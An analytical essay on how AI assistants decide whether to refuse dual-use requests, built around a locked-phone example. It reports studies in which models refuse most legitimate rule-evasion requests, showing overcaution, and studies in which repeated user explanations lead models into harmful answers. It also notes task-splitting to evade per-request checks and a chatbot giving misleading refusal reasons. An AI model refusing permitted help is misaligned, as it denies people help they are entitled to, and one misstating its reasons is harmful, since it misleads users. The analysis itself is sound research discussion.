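An assistant that knows what someone intends still has to decide whether the intention is bad. Suppose a woman's husband has put a code on her own phone to stop her calling her sister, and she asks how to get round it. She openly intends to defeat a lock and break his rule, but she is doing nothing wrong.

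Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested how models handle requests of this sort. They had a language model write 1,290 messages from people who wanted help evading a rule, imposed by anyone from a national government to a landlord or a family. In some, which served as controls, the rule was fair and the user had no good excuse. In the others, something undermined it:

- The authority had no right to make the rule, such as a regulator acting outside its jurisdiction.
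- The rule itself was unjust or absurd.
- The authority applied a reasonable rule unfairly, for example by changing it retroactively.
- The rule was sound, but the user had a compelling reason to make an exception.

Eighteen model configurations gave 19,430 responses to requests for help evading undermined rules, and 75.4% of those responses, or about 14,650, were refusals. These included sympathetic answers that sent the user to a lawyer or a complaints procedure. Such answers could be useful, but they still counted as refusals because they didn't help with the evasion the user had asked about.

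The models responded differently to good and bad rules. They helped with 24.6% of the requests about undermined rules, compared with 4.2% of the controls. Some of the refusals can also be explained by the content of the requests, since 57.4% of those about undermined rules called for knowledge that could be dangerous in its own right. But the models still refused 59.6% of the remaining requests.

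Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of the requests about undermined rules, the highest share of any model, but also with 33.5% of the controls. Pattison and colleagues conclude that it is more permissive but no better at telling the two kinds of request apart, though this depends on the measure. The gap between its two rates is 24.5 percentage points, slightly more than the average gap of about 20. But it helped only about 1.7 times as often when the rule was undermined, compared with nearly six times as often for the models as a whole.

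In more than half of the refusals, the model had discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed. Human reviewers thought the automated grader credited models with this too often, so the true share may be lower. Pattison and colleagues infer that models can reason about the rule but that this reasoning doesn't affect what they do.

A more charitable explanation is that an assistant can't stipulate that users' stories are true, as the researchers could. An employee can easily describe a fair rule as a vendetta, and a snoop can easily say he forgot his code. A model might therefore treat the rule as unjust as described and still refuse because the description may be false. That seems reasonable when the rule protects somebody else, but not when the worst outcome is that someone gets round a pointless rule about the colour of a fence. Pattison and colleagues also kept only cases in which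 a moderate, impartial person would see the problem at once, whereas real disputes with employers and landlords are often less clear.

An assistant that decides by purpose must judge both what the user intends and whether that intention is wrong. If it treats every attempt to get round a rule as malicious, better inference will only make it more confident in refusing the woman whose husband locked her phone.

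### Judging the answer instead of the person asking

An assistant could avoid both judgements by ignoring stated purposes. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue for something close to this in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. They gave three leading models two requests to find files in a company's cloud storage that probably held passwords, copy them, and erase the logs that would show it. The requests differed only in their introductions, yet all three models refused one and carried out the other.

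Linder and colleagues regard this as an inconsistency, since the introduction doesn't change what the model does. They are right that an innocuous introduction shouldn't make log deletion acceptable. But their argument is weaker when the introduction is openly malicious, because it is then good evidence about the person who wrote it, and a model that refuses because of it isn't being arbitrary.

Their framework rates each request on five properties. They developed it with security practitioners, who wrote sample requests and labelled them while deliberately ignoring any stated intent. They then looked for pairs of requests that seemed similar but plausibly deserved different treatment, and dropped properties that didn't help separate them. The last two columns below apply the five properties, roughly, to two kinds of help with a locked phone.

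| Property | What it measures | Erasing the phone so that someone can use it again | Reading its contents without the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would perform | Nothing for a snoop, a fair amount for a thief | Most of what a snoop needs |
| Offensive risk | How much harm to expect if the user is hostile | Low | Higher, since it exposes private messages |
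| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer demonstrates | Low | Often high |
| Defensive benefit | How far the answer could improve the user's security | Little | Little |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users would make the request | Common | Fairly common |

The fourth row shows that the framework needs adapting outside cybersecurity. An owner who gets back into her phone recovers her photographs but doesn't make the phone more secure, so a general version would have to count the recovery as a benefit. With that change, the framework gives sensible results. An assistant could explain how to erase a phone to everyone, including the snoop, because erasing it would destroy the messages he wants to read. Instructions for reading the phone's contents are harder to decide on, and the snoop and the owner would get the same decision about them.

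Contribution and complexity together indicate how much more likely the answer makes an attack, and offensive risk indicates how bad the attack would be. Defensive benefit and frequency describe the answer's value to everyone else. The help threshold balances the same things but needs numbers, whereas Linder and colleagues use rough levels.

In one of Linder and colleagues' pairs, both requests are for ways to make a program start automatically, the first on an ordinary Windows computer and the second on a piece of network equipment. Three established frameworks for classifying attacks put both in the same category, since an intruder might use either technique to keep access to a system. Linder and colleagues, however, rate the Windows request as low risk, quite common among legitimate users and within reach of someone with one to three years' experience. They rate the equipment request as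 medium risk, quite uncommon among legitimate users and requiring an expert.

Linder and colleagues leave each organisation to choose a policy for turning the ratings into decisions. The strictest of their sample policies allows an answer only if the request's offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. That policy would block both requests, because their defensive benefit is rated negligible, even though administrators often need the Windows answer. Linder and colleagues haven't measured how any of the policies would affect real attackers and defenders, and so far experts have to do the rating by hand.

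Under a rule that judges requests by their content, requesters who hide their intent gain nothing from a better cover story, because the rule ignores stated purposes. Their best option is to divide the task into pieces that each contribute little, as attackers did in GTG-1002, a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that rating requests one at a time can miss this tactic.

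When an assistant decides by content, legitimate users don't have to explain themselves, and a refusal is less insulting if nobody else gets the same steps either. But explaining doesn't help them. An owner with an excellent reason gets the same answer as a man who has just announced that he is stalking his ex. I don't think consistency justifies that. A confession is rare and informative enough that an assistant should act on it even if it otherwise decides by content.

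### Expected frequency and the base rate

The framework's fifth property, expected frequency, also reintroduces purpose. Linder and colleagues include it mainly because refusing a common request inconveniences more people. But they add that a request legitimate users rarely make is a weak sign of malicious intent, which is a judgement about who is asking.

It is a weak sign because it covers only half of the comparison. Suppose that in a given month:

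- 980 owners and 20 snoops ask how to get into a locked phone.
- 10 owners and no snoops ask how to unlock a model that went out of production years ago.
- 10 forensic examiners and 10 snoops ask how to read a phone without leaving any trace.

The second and third requests are equally rare among legitimate users, so they would get the same rating for frequency. But half of the people who make the third request are malicious, while none of those who make the second are. Linder and colleagues suggest that a future version could add the expected frequency of non-legitimate use. The ratio between the two frequencies, which would give the base rate for each kind of content, might matter more than either alone, they suggest.

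The assistant would then consider the purposes of everyone who wants a particular answer instead of guessing one requester's purpose. This avoids most of the objections to inferring purpose. The assistant doesn't need to search anyone's history, and a false story about a forgotten code doesn't change how many snoops want the steps. It is still unfair to honest people with unusual needs, such as the forensic examiners, who would be refused because of what others would do with the same answer.

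The frequencies are also hard to estimate. Linder and colleagues found that experts' ratings depended on where the experts had worked, and recommend using data instead. But to sort the senders in its logs into owners and snoops, a developer would have to identify their purpose, which the content rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The rules that Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Neither company bases refusal decisions on a single criterion. Under Anthropic's constitution, the decision depends on the user's purpose when the user states one, as in the whittling example. Otherwise it depends on a base-rate judgement about the likely purposes of 1,000 imagined senders, unless the possible harm is so high or so low that the decision rests on severity.

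The crowd Claude imagines depends on what the message asks for. The 1,000 people who ask how to get into a locked phone are a different group from the 1,000 who ask how to do it without the owner noticing. The exercise therefore lets Claude compare legitimate and malicious users, a comparison missing from the framework by Linder and colleagues. But Claude has to imagine the proportions, and the exercise gives it no way to determine whether 2% or 0.1% of the crowd are snoops.

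OpenAI relies more on explicit rules. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to "assume best intentions" when a request was ambiguous and had some acceptable readings. In its main example, the assistant should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, even though a thief could use the same list. OpenAI conceded that this was "not ideal" and treated deceiving the assistant as misuse by the user, who might lose their account.

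In that example, the stated purpose decides whether the assistant answers, but the content limits what it says. The model answer for the shopkeeper lists methods without giving detailed instructions. For more dangerous information, the purpose did not matter, and the assistant was not to give precise instructions for making methamphetamine in any context, even for a historical or educational question.

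These rules don't settle how to answer the bare phone request. Assuming the best about the user points towards a full answer. But under the same version, the assistant was supposed to stick to neutral facts when information had both legitimate and harmful uses, and to leave out detailed step-by-step instructions. An owner who has forgotten her code needs those instructions.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. "Intent" there mostly means what people want to achieve, not whether they mean harm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company's description of this value as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". A new subsection explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what someone intends. Severity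 matters mainly under the second value, minimising harm, which requires models to respect firm safety boundaries and consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions.

The new text also warns about the danger of a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The passage is about paternalism, and its example is a user who might regret sending an angry email, but the same reasoning applies to suspicion. A model that predicts a woman might read her husband's messages shouldn't treat that prediction as a decision she has made.

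Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found the new one similar to the old "philosophically and practically", with its red lines unchanged, so the approach to ambiguous requests has probably survived in some form. He also complains that in many of the new examples several reasons support the same answer, so they don't teach a model what to do when reasons conflict, as they do in the locked phone case. A clearer rule also might not determine how ChatGPT responds. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

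## Partial answers, questions back and proof of identity

Besides answering in full or refusing, an assistant that gets the bare phone request could answer in part, ask a question first, or require proof of who is asking. These options help only if they preserve more of the owner's benefit than of the snoop's.

### Answering in part

Suppose again that 980 owners and 20 snoops send the bare phone request, and that full instructions bring a benefit of 1 per owner and a harm of 100 per snoop. Instead of giving full instructions, the assistant could describe in general terms where screen locks are weak, or it could explain how to regain access through the manufacturer, who would ask for proof of purchase. The values in the table are hypothetical.

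| Response | Benefit per owner | Harm per snoop | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1 | 100 | −1,020 |
| General account of weak spots | 0.2 | 30 | −404 |
| Recovery through the manufacturer | 0.6 | 5 | +488 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving only the general account reduces the owner's benefit proportionally more than the snoop's, because an owner who isn't technical can't do much with it, while a determined snoop can look up the rest. Recovery through the manufacturer works better because the manufacturer can check proof of ownership and the assistant can't. The OpenSafeIntent results fit this pattern, since 58% of high-level answers to ambiguous prompts were unsafe, compared with 19% of answers that reframed the task. But reframing doesn't help people who can't use the alternative, and the woman who wants the photographs from her dead father's phone may not have his receipt.

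OpenAI trains its models to give partial answers by a method that *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes in two stages. In the first, a model learns from examples written with the company's safety policy in view. Each example uses one of three responses: a direct answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, or a polite refusal with a reason and some alternatives. In the second stage, the model produces its own answers, and automated graders score each one for helpfulness, h, and safety, s, on scales from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

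r = h × s

A severe violation scores 0 for safety, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. Suppose full instructions for getting into the phone scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety. Their reward would be 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If a curt refusal scored 0.1 for helpfulness and a safe partial answer scored 0.6, and both scored 1 for safety, their rewards would be 0.1 and 0.6. An answer can score well for helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering good alternatives, so the training should improve refusals too.

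The formula has no term for the probability that the user means harm. OpenAI's policy is based instead on whether an answer would make harm materially easier. For example, a model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not a detailed method. Purpose still counts when the user states it. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse them even general information that it would give anyone else.

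OpenAI's researchers compared a model trained to refuse with one trained to give safe completions, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The two experimental models differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. Its safe answers were also more helpful, especially on prompts with malicious wording, where they scored on average more than one point higher on a scale from 1 to 4. Much of that gain came from replacing flat refusals with warnings and alternatives. Outside reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared the two models on prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

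The released models differed more, although their safety training wasn't the only difference between them. GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new safety training, responded safely to dual-use prompts 9 percentage points more often than o3, which had the old training. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers risked moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

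Partial answers still leave some honest users without what they need. When a prompt asked for the current, wiring and battery needed to set off a firework composition, GPT-5 withheld the numbers, referred the user to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered a circuit template to fill in. A licensed pyrotechnician with the data sheet loses little by this, but a student with a physics exercise doesn't get her answer.

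Models from other developers also combine refusals with help. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, studied 16 models released between 2024 and 2026 and found that 39% of the models' refusals included substantive, safer help, though they didn't measure its quality. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a steering method that keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

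### Asking a question first

An honest user who gets a cautious first answer can often get more by explaining herself. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, measured how much more. They took 398 requests that looked harmful and gave each one a harmless purpose. For example, a user who asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media is taking a marketing course. For each purpose, they drew up a checklist, averaging 18 items, of the information the user would need, and removed anything that could enable harm.

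A language model then played the user in 5,970 scripted conversations. In some, the user explained the purpose of the request or asked again in light of it. In others, the user only objected, reworded the request or said something like "I see, okay." The table shows five of the 14 models. The first three columns of figures show the share of the checklist that each model covered, and the last two show the share of conversations with a harmful answer.

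| Model | Covered at first | Covered if purpose stated at the start | Covered after explanations | Harmful at first | Harmful by the end, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 65.4% | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 52.1% | 57.4% | 18.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 52.5% | 5.6% | 28.9% |
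| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 9.4% | 65.0% |

Stating the purpose at the start at least doubled what these five models provided, so they had been withholding information they could give. When the user explained the purpose later, 13 of the 14 models provided even more than when it was stated at the start, perhaps partly because a conversation allows several answers. Coverage rose 16.4 percentage points above the model's average in turns where the user gave a reason, but fell 7.1 points below it in turns where the user only challenged the refusal.

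Harmful answers became more common in every model, though much less so in Claude Haiku 4.5 than in Qwen3-Next-80B. The measure counts the worst answer in a conversation, so some of the increase is probably due to longer conversations having more chances to go wrong. But GPT-5.4's average worst score, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.4 to 2.1 without explanations and to 2.7 with them, which suggests that the explanations contributed. Once users explained themselves, conversations that began with a flat refusal ended up about as harmful as those that began with a helpful answer.

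Zheng and colleagues gave every simulated user an honest purpose, to find out whether models can revise a mistaken suspicion. But a malicious user could type the same kind of explanation, so a model that accepted every explanation could do as well on this test as one with good judgement. The simulated users also volunteered their reasons, so the test doesn't show whether models can work out what to ask.

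Some users would like a chatbot to ask what they meant. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. One user told a chatbot that alcohol tired him more as he got older, and it replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He would have preferred it to say what it thought he meant and ask if that was right.

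The professionals described asking questions as ordinary clinical practice. One discussed a chatbot's refusal to tell a user where to find methamphetamine. In a clinic, she would ask what the person hoped to get from the drug, because a landlord might have offered to accept it in place of rent. Another said that clinicians assess suicide risk in steps. They ask whether the person has a plan, has the means to carry it out and has tried before, and they respond more urgently as the answers become more worrying.

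This was a small, self-selected group, and only 13 of the users surveyed had been refused while seeking such support. But their situation shows when a question is likely to get a truthful answer. Someone in distress usually wants help that fits, and would get worse help by answering falsely. The snoop has no such reason to be truthful, and he can infer from "Is this your phone?" which answer will get him help.

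It is better for the assistant to ask what the user needs. Suppose it asks whether the user wants to use the phone again or recover what is on it, and if the user only wants to use it, explains how to erase it. A snoop gains nothing by saying he only wants to use the phone, because erasing it removes the data he wants to see. If 600 of the 980 owners only want a working phone, the assistant can help 600 people it would otherwise have refused. The question doesn't stop a thief, because he also wants a phone he can use.

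The other 380 owners want the same thing as the snoops, who now make up 5% of the group. More questions won't separate them unless the true answer is much harder for a snoop to fake than for an owner to give. A lawyer who is suspicious of a client can ask for documents at this point.

### Checking who is asking

Developers have also started to ask for documents from people working in computer security and biology. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, revised in October 2026, relaxes the safeguards on some of the company's strongest models for security professionals. OpenAI has a similar scheme called Daybreak, and its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets the terms of access for life scientists.

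| Scheme | Who can apply | What it allows | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Photo ID, a description of the work, and registration details for organisations |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | As above, plus evidence of past work or accreditation and staff background checks |
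| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids | As above, plus an in-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models | Identity and intended use |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on newer models, and access to specialised ones | The organisation, its security work and its intended use |
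| OpenAI, biology | Organisations | Approved life-science research on its main models | Identity, affiliation, and a purpose that fits the institution's mission |

Anthropic's biology scheme is less developed. As of August 2026, its Fable models blocked professional biology questions altogether. Anthropic was setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to its Mythos models, and had enrolled the first participants.

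Identity checks make requesters less likely to be malicious, because forging a passport takes far more effort than getting a real one. Suppose 2% of the public who ask a dangerous question mean harm, but only 0.1% of verified users who ask it do. An assistant that answers only when fewer than 1% of requesters mean harm can then answer the verified users and refuse the rest. The check also attaches a name to the request, so a malicious user, who normally loses nothing by trying, can lose access and is much easier to trace.

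A passport shows who someone is, but not what they intend to do. A professional tester who passes every check may still want to read his ex's messages. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and both OpenAI and Anthropic keep some safeguards in place for approved users. Anthropic prohibits requests that state a malicious intent at every tier, so the blunt wording still leads to a refusal.

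These schemes also exclude honest people. *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, objects that ordinary academics get blanket refusals while selected institutions get access, and that this is especially hard on scientists in countries such as Brazil. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. The program is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company.

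Individuals can fail verification without ever learning why. In another forum post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher says that Anthropic approved him instantly but OpenAI turned him down even though his identity check had succeeded. OpenAI tells rejected applicants that its support staff can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it. It has also removed approved accounts after finding a technical fault in its verification process, and asked their owners to apply again.

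Applicants also give up some privacy. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* describes how Anthropic's identity check builds a template of the user's face from a selfie and matches it to an official document. An outside company, Persona, does the processing. Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 and backed out after its users objected. According to Anthropic, Persona holds the documents and selfies, and its contract limits their use to verification and fraud prevention. Anthropic also keeps data from most participants' work to watch for misuse.

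A verified account is worth stealing because the thief gets its permissions. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual members had to start using a physical security key in September 2026. A passkey stored on a phone or computer doesn't qualify, because the credential must be impossible to copy off the device. Anthropic requires members to replace, at least every seven days, the keys their software uses to access its models. Its Defense tier will stop accepting long-lived keys on 15 December 2026.

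Such measures are better at stopping an outside thief than a dishonest employee. OpenAI therefore asks organisations, in its biology terms, to name someone responsible for insider threats and to report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

None of this would work well for the locked phone. Few people would send a passport and a selfie to ask an everyday question, and a passport doesn't show whose phone it is. A receipt would be better evidence, and the manufacturer can check one, so sending the owner there is a useful partial answer.

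### Refusing without accusing

An honest user who is refused may learn what the assistant suspects her of. An earlier study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tested how people react to different kinds of refusal. It asked 480 people in the United States to play users with assigned motives. A participant might ask for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or as someone who wanted to use them to offend a group. Each participant rated eight replies. Some were full answers, and others gave only general information, offered related help, refused with a reason or refused flatly.

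All the refusals scored worse than full answers. Giving general information without usable detail lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction the least, by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The motive assigned to participants made hardly any difference overall. Zheng and colleagues go too far when they conclude that developers should shift their attention from detecting harmful intent to writing thoughtful refusals. The ratings measure how a reply feels to the person asking, and satisfying someone who wants to snoop is not a reason to help them. The participants were also only pretending to have bad motives.

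The most popular kind of refusal was designed to be vague and not to mention that it left anything out, so people may have minded it less because they didn't notice they were being refused. One user whom Tang and colleagues interviewed had learned to spot such replies and called them camouflage. She preferred hard refusals, even though they had made her feel ashamed, because at least she knew what was happening. An owner who doesn't realise an answer is incomplete may give up, thinking there is no better one.

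Recent models usually refuse openly, but they often blame the user. Li and colleagues gave 16 models 200 harmful prompts and classified the replies using linguistic research on how people refuse. According to that research, a refusal threatens the other person's "face", the self-image they want others to respect, and people soften the threat with apologies, hedges and excuses. The models rarely did this. They gave an ethical reason in 70% of refusals, such as that the request was harmful or illegal, cited their own rules in only 6%, and gave no reason in 23%. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in 4% or less.

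Condemnation may be fair when somebody asks for help with a stabbing, and many of the prompts were that blatant, but it would be a bad habit to carry over to ambiguous requests. About 40% of refusals in the suicide and self-harm category also described the request as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude. Even a reply that expresses concern can come across as an accusation. When a prompt asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 encouraged the user to see a mental health professional about any thoughts of harming others. A crime novelist might reasonably feel insulted by that reply.

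An assistant can decline the bare phone request without accusing anyone by giving a reason about the answer itself. It could say that it doesn't give out the steps because they would work on anybody's phone, and add that the manufacturer can help an owner who has a receipt. Like the driver who hints at a bribe, the assistant doesn't state its suspicion. The owner has less cause for offence because the reason applies to everyone, and the snoop has no accusation to dispute.

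The reason given for a refusal also has to be true. Another chatbot, Replika, avoids hard refusals by saying that it is still learning how to talk about a topic. One interviewee found this kinder, but it is misleading if the developer has blocked the topic. An assistant that gives most people the steps can't truthfully tell the user who mentioned a light sleeper that it never shares them. It could say that it won't help anyone get into a phone without the owner's knowledge, which describes the request without accusing the user of snooping.

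A fully candid assistant would also name the clue that led it to withhold the steps. That would let an innocent user clear up a misunderstanding, but it would also tell a snoop what to leave out when he starts a new conversation. There is much less reason to hide that the answer is incomplete, since the snoop already knows he didn't get the steps, while the owner may not know there were any.
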